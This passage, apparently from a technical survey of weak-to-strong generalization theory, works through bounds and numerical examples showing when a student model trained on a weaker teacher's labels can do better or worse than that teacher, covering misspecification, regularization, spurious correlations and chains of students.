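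Yao and colleagues cover the misspecified case for reverse KL and a class that is convex in probabilities. Their bound for a student ŝ trained on n weak labels holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

KL(f‖ŝ) ≤ KL(f‖t) − KL(ŝ‖t) + O(√ε) + O(√(C/n)) + O(√(log(1/δ)/n)).

C measures the complexity of the class, as in Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 2. The sampling terms shrink at the rate n^(−1/2), faster than the n^(−1/4) in that theorem, but the approximation term is still of order √ε.

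With unlimited labels and exact training, the law of cosines shows where √ε comes from. Let f* be the best function in the class. Splitting f − s into (f* − s) and (f − f*) gives

gain = KL(s‖t) + ⟨f* − s, logit s − logit t⟩ + ⟨f − f*, logit s − logit t⟩.

The middle term is at least zero because f* is in the class. By Pinsker's inequality, the length of f − f* is at most √(ε/2). If d is the length of logit s − logit t, then

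gain ≥ KL(s‖t) − d√(ε/2).

As with squared error, the gain can fall short of the misfit by an amount of order √ε, but the harm itself is only of order ε. Let m be the smallest value of p(1 − p) for any probability p between the student's answer and the teacher's. KL(s‖t) is then at least md²/2, so the gain is at least md²/2 − d√(ε/2). The smallest value of this expression over all d is −ε/(4m), which means that

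harm ≤ ε/(4m).

If the student's and teacher's probabilities all lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the harm is at most 2.8 times ε. If they range from 0.01 to 0.99, the limit rises to about 25 times ε. Confident predictions therefore weaken the guarantee, even if they are correct.

Reverse training can miss the best function in the class even when the teacher is perfect. In the last example, it averages the logits and gives 0.786, but 0.75 has the lowest cross-entropy. The harm is 0.067, slightly more than ε, which was the limit for squared error.

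Yao and colleagues favor reverse KL because it concentrates on the answers that the teacher gives high probability and is less sensitive to the rest, which may be mostly noise. They acknowledge that the same property could amplify extreme noise or the teacher's biases.

They also prove bounds that need neither convexity nor realizability. For example, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at most (√2/γ)√KL(t‖s), where γ is the smallest probability that any model outputs. In their experiments γ was 0.001, which makes the constant about 1,400. At a misfit of 0.01, the bound is then too loose to be useful, because it allows an improvement of 141 when no model with probabilities of at least 0.001 can have an error above 6.9.

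### Lower loss with lower accuracy

All of these results concern the loss. Users often care more about accuracy, which depends only on whether the model gives the right answer a probability above 0.5. Mulgund and Pabbaraju expect loss and accuracy to improve together in practice but note that their theory does not guarantee it.

Cross-entropy can improve while accuracy gets worse, even when every assumption holds. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.6 for every input, and the student must give the same probability for every input. The teacher says 0.55 for 70 percent of inputs and 0.01 for the other 30 percent. Ordinary training gives the average, 0.388.

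| | KL(f‖model) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.63 | 54% |
| Student | 0.09 | 40% |

The student has a much lower loss than the teacher because it avoids the teacher's extreme mistake on 30 percent of inputs. But it answers "no" to everything, so it no longer picks the likelier answer on the other 70 percent, where the teacher did. Reverse training gives "yes" a probability of 0.22, which also lowers the loss and makes the student answer "no" every time.

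### A student at 50 percent with a teacher that is always right

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, constructed a more extreme case. They studied boosting, which combines simple rules into a weighted vote, but their main example applies equally to a logistic head with two features and no constant term. It consists of four examples, all with the true label "yes":

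- one at (1, 0)
- two at (γ, −γ)
- one at (γ, 5γ)

Here γ is a positive number below 1/6. The first coordinate is positive for all four examples, so a linear rule that uses only its sign classifies them all correctly. Long and Servedio flip each label independently with a fixed probability below one half. They prove that for any such probability and a wide range of convex losses, there is a γ for which the linear rule that minimizes the loss on the flipped labels gets both copies of (γ, −γ) wrong, so its accuracy on the true labels is 50 percent.

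The logistic loss behind ordinary cross-entropy is one of these losses. With a flip probability of 10 percent and unlimited labels, training on flipped labels is equivalent to training on soft labels of 0.9. For γ = 0.04, the best weights are about 2.75 and 4.50:

| Example | Copies | Teacher's probability of "yes" | Student's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| (0.04, −0.04) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
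| (0.04, 0.2) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.73 |

The example at (1, 0) limits the first weight. A weight large enough to give the other examples a probability of 0.9 would make the student almost certain at (1, 0), and the 10 percent of labels that are "no" would then add a very large loss. The student can fit the other examples better by raising the second weight. This improves the fit at (0.04, 0.2), where the second coordinate is large, but worsens it at (0.04, −0.04), where the second coordinate is small and negative. The student's average training loss is 0.548. A student that used only the first coordinate would classify every example correctly, but its average loss would be at least 0.572.

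One can read this as a case where the teacher's preferred answer is always right but the student cannot represent the teacher's confidence. The teacher is equally confident about all four examples, whereas a linear student must be much more confident about (1, 0) than about an example close to the origin. Long and Servedio similarly explain that a linear rule has to choose between many low-loss errors and a few high-loss ones, while an unrestricted model could give all errors the same low loss by being equally unsure everywhere.

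If the teacher gave hard labels, every label would be "yes", and a student trained to a sufficiently low loss would classify all four examples correctly. A constant term would also solve this case, since the student could output 0.9 everywhere. But it would not help if the data also contained a mirror image of each example, with its coordinates negated and the true label "no". By symmetry, the best constant would be zero, and the student would learn the same two weights.

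Regularization does not always protect the student. For early stopping, Long and Servedio rotate the examples so that the bad solution lies along one coordinate axis, and the boosting algorithm reaches that solution in its first step. For a cap on the total size of the weights, they use examples at (2γ, −γ) and (−γ, 2γ), with slightly more copies of the first. Equal weights would classify both correctly. But when γ is tiny, the capped scores are so close to zero that the loss is almost a straight line, and putting all the weight on the first coordinate minimizes it. The resulting rule gets the second example wrong, so its error rate is just under one half.

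Further experiments used 21 binary features, and a simple majority vote of the features always matched the original labels. After 10 percent of the labels were flipped, three boosting algorithms had average training errors of 27 to 33 percent. LogitBoost, the one that uses the logistic loss, averaged 30 percent.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the linear model class causes the failure, not the convex loss or the boosting algorithm. This agrees with the confidence explanation, because a class that could represent the teacher's 0.9 for every example would also keep its correct answers.

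### When does a convex loss lead to an accurate student?

A convex loss such as cross-entropy is a surrogate for the error rate, which is much harder to minimize directly. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows that minimizing the surrogate can fail to find a linear rule with a low error rate even when one exists. It then analyzes how much a margin helps, meaning that the good rule puts most examples on the correct side of its decision boundary and at some distance from it.

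The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z), where z is the model's score times the label. Labels are +1 or −1, so z is positive when the model is right. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B, and some linear rule achieves z ≥ 1 on all but a fraction ν of the labels. The rule's hinge loss is zero on the labels it fits and at most B + 1 on the others, so its average loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The trained model's average loss can't be higher, and its error rate is at most its loss, so its error rate on the training labels is also at most (B + 1)ν. The paper proves that no convex loss has a worst-case guarantee more than about twice as good.

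This bound is useful only if the largest scores are not much larger than the margin. In the table above, the rule that uses only the first coordinate needs a weight of 25 to reach a score of 1 at (0.04, −0.04), and that weight gives a score of 25 at (1, 0). With 10 percent of labels flipped, the bound on the error rate is 26 × 0.1 = 2.6, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

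Other assumptions about the inputs give much better results. Talwar (2020) proves in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* that minimizing a surrogate loss can yield negligible error on the correct labels even if an adversary has changed a constant fraction of them. The inputs are unit vectors in d dimensions, and a linear rule must separate the two classes with a margin of at least a constant times 1/√d. Within each class, the inputs must be spread almost equally in all directions and follow a nearly log-concave distribution (the normal distribution is log-concave). Long and Servedio's examples do not satisfy these conditions because they sit at three isolated points. A student whose frozen features did satisfy these conditions could learn the right answers without matching its teacher's confidence.

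## Do newer theories do without convexity and realizability?

Several recent theories prove gains without assuming that the student class is convex and contains the target, but each makes another assumption instead. When the student cannot represent an important part of the target, either that assumption fails or the theory no longer guarantees a gain.

### A bound with no assumptions about the class

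Xu and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their proof needs neither convexity nor realizability. They treat the teacher as random, since a different training sample would have produced a different teacher, and average over all possible teachers and their students.

Many teachers may lead to the same student s. Let t̄ be the average of the teachers that could have produced s, weighted by how likely each one is. Xu and colleagues call t̄ the posterior mean teacher. Under squared loss, they prove that

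average gain ≥ average misfit − 2√(D × S),

where S is the student's average error and D is the average squared distance between s and t̄. The subtracted term is the residual.

The proof can start from an identity used earlier for the convex case:

gain = M + 2⟨t − s, s − f⟩.

Averaging this over all the teachers that lead to the same student replaces t with t̄ in the inner product, because s and f stay fixed. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how negative that product can be.

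Charikar and colleagues used convexity and realizability to determine the sign of the inner product. Xu and colleagues do not determine the sign, and instead lower the guaranteed gain by the most that the inner product could reduce it. If both assumptions hold, the sign is known and we recover Theorem 1.

This argument does not depend on how the student was trained. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues prove a version for any two models, even independent ones. Suppose the teacher and student are independent draws from the same distribution, with the truth as its mean and variance V. The average misfit is then 2V, but the average gain is zero. The inequality still holds because the residual is also 2V.

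### One fixed teacher

With a single fixed teacher, there is nothing to average over. The posterior mean teacher is the teacher itself, D equals the misfit M, and the bound becomes

gain ≥ M − 2√(M × S).

This holds for any two models and any target, because it restates the triangle inequality. It guarantees a gain only if M > 4S, meaning that the student is more than twice as far from the teacher as from the truth, so one must already know that the student is accurate. For a convex class the corresponding condition was M > 4ε, which is easier to meet because S is never smaller than ε.

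In the two-input example from the beginning, the misfit and the student's error are both 2.5, whether the true answers are (2, 4) or (5, 5). So the bound is −2.5 in both cases, although the student gains 2.5 in the first. Theorem 1 gives the correct gain in that case because it uses the fact that (2, 4) is in the class.

Having many possible teachers doesn't improve the bound if each one produces a different student. The teacher can then be identified from the student, so the bound is the same as for a fixed teacher.

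### Matching the average teacher

Xu and colleagues also show that D equals the average misfit minus the variance among teachers that share a student. The residual is therefore zero if the misfit consists entirely of that variance. The student then equals the posterior mean teacher. Its gain is the variance removed by averaging, and it still makes any error that the mean teacher makes.

The straight-line student shows what this condition requires. The target is x², and r is the part of x² that no line can fit, with mean square ε. Suppose the teacher is x² + 2r or x² − 2r with equal probability. The student learns the line x − 1/6 from either teacher, so the posterior mean teacher is their average, x². The average misfit is 5ε and the residual is 2ε. The bound is therefore 3ε, which equals the gain.

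If the teachers are more accurate, at x² + ½r and x² − ½r, the average misfit falls to 1.25ε, but the residual is still 2ε, and the student is worse than its teacher by 0.75ε. The teachers average to the truth, x², but the student can't match that average because no line equals x². Whenever the teachers that share a student average to the truth, the student can match their average only if it can represent the truth, which is again the realizability assumption.

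### The ridge-regression example

Xu and colleagues give one setting in which the residual vanishes. The inputs have d independent normal coordinates, each with variance 1/d. The teacher is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and its weights vary randomly with variance B around fixed means. The student has a layer of far more than d random features and trains its last layer by ridge regression on n weak labels. As n, d and the number of features grow, n/d approaches a number γ₂ below 1. The average misfit then tends to B(1 − γ₂) and the residual tends to zero, so the gain also tends to B(1 − γ₂).

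When there are fewer labels (n) than coordinates (d), the student learns about the teacher's weights in only n of the d directions. It fits the teacher in those directions and outputs roughly zero in the others. The teacher's random output has mean square B, and the student drops the share of it, 1 − γ₂, that lies in the unseen directions.

The result of Xu and colleagues requires a student much larger than its teacher, which they emphasize, but it also assumes that the sum of the teachers' squared mean weights stays bounded as d grows. The mean square of the average teacher's output therefore shrinks to zero. On average, these teachers provide almost no information about the target, and nothing is lost by ignoring them. For example, let B be 1, γ₂ be 0.25 and the target's mean square be 0.5. The teacher's error tends to 1.5 and the student's to 0.75, but a model that always outputs zero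 has an error of 0.5.

The result changes if the average teacher is correct and the target's mean square, μ, does not vanish. The student then loses a share 1 − γ₂ of the truth along with the same share of the noise:

gain → (B − μ)(1 − γ₂).

This is Li and Cai's formula for linear classes, with the directions that the labels cover replacing the class. Their formula is the teacher's error outside the class minus ε. If B is 0.1 and μ is 1, the teacher's error is 0.1 and the student's is 0.775. The student does worse than its teacher whenever the signal is stronger than the noise.

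### What the bound implies for cross-entropy

The inequality extends to other Bregman divergences. For the usual cross-entropy against the truth, the posterior mean teacher averages logits instead of probabilities. From this version, Xu and colleagues infer that a student with more confident (lower-entropy) predictions is more likely to beat its teacher. But the entropy appears in their inequality only because the misfit KL(s‖t) contains it, and a student can't change its entropy while everything else stays fixed. If the true probability is 0.6 and a student's prediction moves from 0.7 to 0.9, its entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.33, but its KL error rises from 0.02 to 0.31, and the residual term accounts for the difference.

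Their analysis of reverse cross-entropy, which is KL(s‖t) without the entropy term, is more useful for a misspecified student. This loss is linear in the student's probability, so the teacher's confidence only determines how much each example counts. In Long and Servedio's four examples, the teacher always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, so minimizing this loss maximizes the student's average probability of "yes". The best weights push all four probabilities towards 1, so the student classifies every example correctly but becomes overconfident.

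### Mistakes with correct neighbors

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study classification and need no convexity. They give every input a set of neighbors, such as the paraphrases of a sentence. Their theorem relies on two properties:

- The student is robust at an input if it gives the neighbors the same answer.
- The data expand if correctly labeled inputs have enough mislabeled neighbors. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled inputs from a family that depends on the student class. If it contains a share p of the correctly labeled inputs, its neighbors must include more than a share cp of the mislabeled ones.

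A robust student that is right about the inputs the teacher labels correctly must then also be right about many of the inputs the teacher mislabels. It could copy the teacher's mistakes only by becoming less robust or by getting some of the correctly labeled inputs wrong.

Let α be the teacher's error rate, below one half, among inputs with the same true answer. If the student is robust everywhere and does not disagree with the teacher too often, Lang and colleagues prove that

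student's error rate ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 1.5c),

where the disagreement is the share of inputs on which student and teacher differ. Another term covers inputs where the student is not robust. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that only give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbors.

Suppose every positive review has ten paraphrases, the teacher labels two of them negative, and the student must give all ten the same label. If the student labels them positive, it disagrees with the teacher on 20 percent of inputs. Since c is essentially 1, the bound is 0.2 − 0.1, or 10 percent, while the student's actual error is zero. If the teacher had mislabeled all ten paraphrases of some reviews, those mistakes would have no correctly labeled neighbors, and the student could copy them.

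This student is also misspecified if paraphrases can differ in their true answers. Suppose two of the ten are sarcastic and negative, and the teacher labels all ten correctly. The student still answers "positive" every time, so its error is 20 percent, while the teacher's is zero. The theorem does not apply, because the student disagrees with every weak label on the two negative reviews.

The requirement that a robust student fit the weak labels therefore acts as a realizability assumption. If the teacher is wrong 5 percent of the time and every robust student is wrong at least 30 percent of the time, then every robust student disagrees with the teacher at least 25 percent of the time. Even with c equal to 1, the bound guarantees a gain only when the student and teacher disagree less than 7.5 percent of the time.

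Unlike realizability, this requirement is partly measurable without clean labels, since disagreement and robustness depend only on the models' outputs. Measuring expansion does take clean labels. Lang and colleagues tried it on movie reviews, with a teacher that checks whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often and abstains if there is a tie. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. The table gives the worst results from five training runs:

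| True answer | c | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly predicts that the student will outperform its teacher on negative reviews. It allows the student to do worse on positive reviews, where it was in fact slightly worse. These bounds are estimates because Lang and colleagues used a heuristic search for the set with the worst expansion, which may have missed it, so the true expansion c could be lower.

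Unlike Theorem 1, a second theorem covers inputs that the teacher leaves unlabeled. The student's error on these inputs was 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones. A student that only counts words could instead have put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", copied the teacher exactly and learned nothing about the other reviews.

### Noise in the teacher's training data

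Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study a teacher that errs mainly because its own training labels were noisy. Both models fit linear functions of pretrained features. The teacher uses d_t feature dimensions and n clean labels with noise variance σ², and the student uses d_s dimensions and N weak labels. A further number, k, measures how many dimensions the two models share. For normally distributed features, the variances are

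teacher: σ²d_t/(n − d_t − 1),

student: σ²(k + (d_t − k)d_s/N)/(n − d_t − 1).

The student copies the teacher's noise in the dimensions they share. The noise in the teacher's other dimensions acts like independent label noise, which averages out as N grows. Dong and colleagues compare this to recognizing a car's brand, where a student that uses the logo is hardly affected by a teacher's mistakes about the shape of the body. With d_t = 200, d_s = 100 and N = 1,000, the student's variance is about 15 percent of the teacher's if k is 10, and about half if k is 90.

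These formulas describe only the variance. The student's squared bias can exceed the teacher's by as much as ε, the student's approximation error. Dong and colleagues assume that the approximation errors of both the student and the teacher are small compared with σ², so that variance dominates. This is an approximate form of realizability.

Training the teacher on more clean labels can remove the guarantee. In the example with k = 10, let σ² be 0.01 and ε be 0.0004. The reduction in variance is 1.71/(n − 201), which exceeds ε only while n is below about 4,500. With more training data than that, the teacher has too little noise left to guarantee that the student improves on it. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the student could fail to beat its teacher when σ² was about as small as the two approximation errors combined. Xu and colleagues found that bias outweighed variance in their language-model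 experiments, so the assumption that variance dominates may not hold for such models.

Reducing variance also does not correct an error that every possible teacher shares. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) analyze a linear student whose teacher has a fixed bias that the student can represent. They prove that ordinary fine-tuning, without regularization towards the student's original weights, leaves an expected error at least as large as the teacher's squared bias. This is consistent with Theorem 1, since the class is convex and contains the target but the misfit tends to zero. Somerstep and colleagues show that better labels are possible if the target is a weighted average of functions the pretrained model already contains, but this condition again assumes both convexity and realizability.

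### Stopping before the student copies the mistakes

The student in Medvedev and colleagues' theory can represent everything its teacher can. Both are two-layer networks with a random, frozen first layer, and the student is much wider. The teacher has unlimited clean labels, so it errs only because it has too few features.

The student learns different components of the teacher's function at different speeds. After training for time τ, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−λτ) of a component with speed λ. At τ = 5, it has learned 99 percent of a component with speed 1 but 5 percent of one with speed 0.01. If the truth lies in the fast components and the teacher's mistakes in the slow ones, stopping training at that point keeps the truth and removes most of the mistakes.

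Medvedev and colleagues assume that the target consists entirely of a limited number of the components the student learns fastest. This is stricter than realizability, because the student must be able to represent the target and also learn it early. Otherwise, stopping early also discards part of the target.

Under this assumption the gains can be large. In a linear version of the model, the student's error can be on the order of the square of the teacher's error. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that no student in their setting can improve on this quadratic order. If the target has mean square 1 and the teacher's error is T, the student's error is at least ¾T², whatever the stopping time, so a teacher with an error of 0.5 cannot produce a student with an error below about 0.19.

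A weaker version of this limit has a short proof. The best teacher is a projection of the target, so its mean square is 1 − T. Training from zero on the teacher's labels never gives the student a larger mean square. The target has length 1, so the student is at least 1 − √(1 − T) away from it. This distance is at least T/2, so the student's error is at least T²/4. The same limit applies to a chain in which each student teaches the next, so repeating the process can't produce an excellent student from a very poor teacher.

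Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that networks with the common ReLU activation also reach the quadratic rate if all the target's components are learned at the same speed. They assume that the random features behave like normally distributed ones. They split the student's error into a bias that falls during training and a variance that rises as the student picks up the quirks of the teacher's random features. When the target's components are learned at different speeds, the improvement can be less than quadratic because they need different stopping times.

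### Which failures each theory covers

| Theory | Teacher error that the student avoids | What replaces realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Random error that averages out over teachers with the same student | The student matches the average of those teachers |
| Lang and colleagues | Mistakes that a robust student cannot copy | A robust student fits the weak labels |
| Dong and colleagues | Noise in dimensions the student does not share | Both approximation errors are small compared with the noise |
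| Medvedev and colleagues | Error in components the student learns slowly | The target lies in components the student learns quickly |

None of these theories rules out a student doing worse than its teacher when the teacher can represent the target and the student cannot. Li and Cai's formula still gives the gain of a linear student trained to convergence on unlimited labels. For a fixed teacher, this gain does not depend on whether the teacher's error came from noise or systematic bias. Noise matters because it is often spread over many directions, so much of it is likely to fall outside the student's class.

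## Is the harm systematic, and can it grow?

The harm from a misspecified student class is systematic, because neither more weak labels nor better training removes it. If the class is convex, the harm is at most ε on average over the training inputs. But it can be far larger for a particular group of inputs, after the inputs change, or at the end of a chain in which each student teaches the next. Penalizing large weights during training can also cause systematic harm, even when the student's class contains the target.

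### Systematic harm and overfitting

Harm is systematic if it remains when the student has unlimited weak labels and exactly minimizes its training objective, including any penalty. Overfitting is different because the student fits chance patterns in a small sample, and more labels reduce the harm.

Suppose the straight-line student learns from a perfect teacher, x², on inputs between 0 and 1. With unlimited labels, its error is ε = 1/180, or about 0.0056. The teacher's error is zero, so all of the student's error is systematic harm. With n labels, scatter adds about 1/(70n) on average, by the sandwich formula. For 100 labels that is 0.00014, so about 97 percent of the harm is systematic.

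In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar split for linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent. They divide the student's error into its own optimization error, noise passed on from the teacher, and a misalignment between the two models' features. For a fixed teacher, more weak labels reduce only the optimization error. More clean labels for the teacher can reduce the noise it passes on, but the misalignment remains even if the teacher is the best possible in its model class.

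### A small average can hide a large local harm

The teacher x² + 0.05 leads to the student x − 7/60. The teacher's squared error is the same everywhere, but the student's is not:

| Input | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0136 |
| 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0178 |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0136 |

The student's error is 3.2 times the teacher's on average and about seven times the teacher's at 0.5. The student is more accurate than the teacher on about 28 percent of inputs, in two bands where the line passes close to the curve.

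For a group that makes up a share p of the inputs, the student's error is at most its average error divided by p, since errors on the other inputs cannot be negative. In a convex class, this gives

student's error on the group ≤ (teacher's average error + ε)/p.

For a group that makes up 1 percent of inputs, the limit on squared error is a hundred times the limit on the average, and a student can come close to it. Suppose the true answer is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, and the student can learn only a constant. The teacher is right about the group, but for everyone else its answers are 0.2 too high half the time and 0.2 too low the other half. The student learns the average label, 0.01. Its average squared error is 0.0099, a quarter of the teacher's 0.0396, but its squared error on the group is 0.98, while the teacher's is zero.

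Something similar happens in ordinary distillation, where a model learns from the predictions of another, usually larger, model. *Teacher's pet* (2021) compares distilled image classifiers with the same classifiers trained on ordinary labels. On a version of the CIFAR-100 dataset in which some classes are rare, distillation raised overall accuracy by about 1 percentage point but lowered accuracy on the ten rarest classes by about 2 points. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 3 points. Distillation can therefore improve average accuracy while reducing it for small groups, though these figures do not show whether the students were worse than their teachers.

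### When the inputs change

Like the earlier line x − 1/6, the student x − 7/60 does badly on inputs between 1 and 2 if nobody retrains it. Its teacher does not:

| Test inputs | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0081 |
| 0.25 to 1.25 | 0.0025 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.0025 | 1.24 |

On the last interval, the student's error is about 500 times the teacher's. Retraining on the teacher's labels for that interval would bring the student's error back to 0.0081.

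If no input is more than W times as common in testing as in training, the student's test error is at most W times its error on the training distribution. The limit for small groups is the special case W = 1/p. No such W exists for the move from [0, 1] to [1, 2], because the new inputs never occur in training.

The teacher in this example stays accurate by assumption. Real teachers can get worse on new inputs too, and unpredictably. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 weak models that differed only in their random seeds and found that performance varied much more across models on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

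### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the answer in the training data but does not determine it. Photographs often show cows in pasture and camels in desert, so a model may rely on the background to identify the animal. Cows in the desert are a minority group. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked what happens when the share of the minority group differs between the teacher's clean data and the inputs it labels for the student.

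Their theory covers linear regression on frozen features, and both models can represent the target. The teacher errs because its clean labels are noisy. Let a be the minority share in the teacher's clean data, b the share in the weakly labeled data and c the share in the test data. G is the squared distance between the two groups in the teacher's features, relative to the spread within each group, and p is a whole number, at least 2, that grows with the number of background features the teacher uses. If the two models' background features are unrelated and weak labels are unlimited, the errors are proportional to

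teacher: p + G(c − a)²,

student: 1 + G(b − a)².

The student benefits from ignoring the teacher's background features, which reduces p to 1. But the student can copy only the teacher's average behavior over the backgrounds in the weakly labeled data. The teacher is most reliable near the average background of its own clean data, so the student's error grows with the gap between a and b.

For example, let p be 2 and G be 25. The minority makes up 40 percent of the teacher's clean data and half of the test data, so the teacher's error is 2.25 units.

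| Minority share in the weakly labeled data | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.25 | −1 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues show that, with a share of 10 percent, the student is worse than its teacher whenever G exceeds 12.5(p − 1), no matter how many weak labels it has. The harm is systematic, though neither model is misspecified. This result doesn't contradict Charikar and colleagues' Theorem 1, which requires the same inputs in training and testing. If b equals c, the two formulas give a gain of p − 1, which is always positive.

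Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on the frozen features of five pretrained vision models, using four image datasets with spurious correlations. When the teacher's clean data were balanced, the average gain rose with the minority share in the weakly labeled data. When the teacher's data were as imbalanced as the original dataset, in which minorities made up at most 5 percent, the gain was positive if the weakly labeled data were equally imbalanced, and it shrank as those data became more balanced. Accuracy on the worst group followed the same pattern. Balancing only the student's data to make the student fairer may therefore reduce the gain.

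### Chains of students

Researchers have proposed using each trained student as the teacher of a more capable model. If every student class is convex, the input distribution stays the same, and each student minimizes its training loss exactly on unlimited labels, then each step adds no more harm than that student's approximation error, so the total harm is at most the sum of these errors along the chain.

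A chain can reach this limit. Let u and v be independent random signs and let the target be u + v. The first student can learn only multiples of u, and the second only multiples of v. With a perfect teacher, the first student learns u, with an error of 1. The second student is then trained on u, which is independent of v, so it learns zero, with an error of 2. With clean labels, it would have learned v, with an error of 1.

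A more capable student doesn't recover what an earlier student lost. If the straight-line student labels the training data for a student that can fit any quadratic, those labels all lie on a line, so the second student learns the same line.

Retraining the same class on its own output changes nothing, because the student is already in the class and fits its own labels perfectly. This also holds for non-convex classes and on new inputs, because a line extended to the interval from 1 to 2 is still a line. But when a student labels new inputs for the next student, its mistakes can be much larger on those inputs, and the next student learns them. If the student x − 7/60 labels the interval from 1 to 2 for a quadratic student, the quadratic student's error is 1.24, although its approximation error is zero.

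Non-convex classes allow much faster growth. When each class contains the target, the earlier triangle argument limits the error to four times the previous model's, so over k steps it could grow by a factor of up to 4ᵏ. Suppose the target is 0, the first teacher answers 0.51, and each student can learn only two constants:

| Student | Constants it can learn | Label it receives | Constant it learns | Squared error |
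|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 or 1 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 or 1.99 | 1 | 1.99 | 3.96 |
| Third | 0 or 3.97 | 1.99 | 3.97 | 15.76 |

The original teacher's error was 0.26. Every student could have learned the exact truth, but each one increases the error it inherits from the model before it. These classes were constructed to make each student fail in turn, so the table shows what the assumptions permit but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

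Gains can compound as well. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a chain of Qwen3 language models on chess puzzles, starting from a model with 0.6 billion parameters that solved 6.9 percent of them. In one version they kept only the weak labels that a small network, trained on puzzles with known answers, judged most likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by students trained directly by the smallest model and by students in a chain:

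| Student's parameters | Direct, unfiltered | Chain, unfiltered | Direct, filtered | Chain, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| 8 billion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 40.1 |
| 14 billion | 38.1 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 48.2 |

The chain beat direct training at every size, though by only 0.5 to 3.1 points without the filter. With the filter, the largest student outperformed a model trained on the same number of the dataset's own answers, which scored 40.0 percent. These students were already pretrained and learned from a limited set of labels, so they could add knowledge at each step, which an exact projection cannot do.

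### When a penalty causes the harm

Regularization can make a student worse than its teacher even when the student's model class contains the target. In a minimal example from Li and Cai, the target is 1 and the student can represent any number, but its penalty makes it learn half of the teacher's output. A perfect teacher outputs 1, so the student outputs ½ and has a squared error of 1/4. The same penalty helps if the teacher outputs 2, because the student then outputs 1 and has zero error.

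For a teacher that answers t, the student's error is (t/2 − 1)² and the teacher's is (t − 1)². The student is worse for every t between 0 and 4/3. The harm is greatest at t = 2/3, where it is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3. This is larger than the student's error on clean labels, which is 1/4. Since ε is zero here, all the harm comes from the penalty.

Li and Cai's general formula explains why a bad teacher can be the better one. If the student's training is any fixed linear operation on the labels,

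student's error = clean-label error + mean square of the copied mistake − 2 × overlap.

The copied mistake is what the teacher's mistake becomes after training. The overlap is the inner product of the copied mistake and the part of the target that training removes. When the teacher answers 2, the copied mistake and the removed part are both ½. The error is the sum of their squares minus twice the overlap, which is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 0. Li and Cai prove that the overlap is zero for all targets and all teachers only if training is an exact projection.

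A penalty also changes what happens when a model class retrains on its own output. The student that halves its labels outputs ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and its error climbs towards 1. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyzes this for flexible regression models. Each round multiplies every component of the labels by d/(c + d), where c is the strength of the penalty and d is large for components that the model fits easily. If c stayed at 0.1, five rounds would leave 62 percent of a component with d = 1 but only 3 percent of one with d = 0.1. Early rounds may therefore remove noise, while later ones remove signal too. In the paper, c changes each round to keep the training error at a fixed tolerance. Eventually the labels are so small that predicting zero is within the tolerance, and the solution collapses to zero.

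Prior beliefs have a similar effect in chains of Bayesian learners. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) analyzes a chain in which each learner starts from the same prior and estimates a number from noisy examples that the previous learner supplies. If every learner gets the same number of examples, the expected distance between the estimate and the prior mean shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.9, about 35 percent of the original distance is left after ten learners. The chain can preserve what the first learner knew if the number of examples per learner grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

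### When a penalty helps

Shrinking the labels helps if the teacher's answers are too noisy. Suppose the true value of a weight varies from task to task with mean zero and mean square 1, and the teacher's estimate adds independent noise with variance 0.25. A student that multiplies the estimate by m has an average squared error of (1 − m)² + 0.25m². The error is 0.25 if the student copies the teacher (m = 1), 0.20 at the best factor, m = 0.8, and 0.31 at m = 0.5. If the teacher had already multiplied its estimate by 0.8, any further shrinking would add error.

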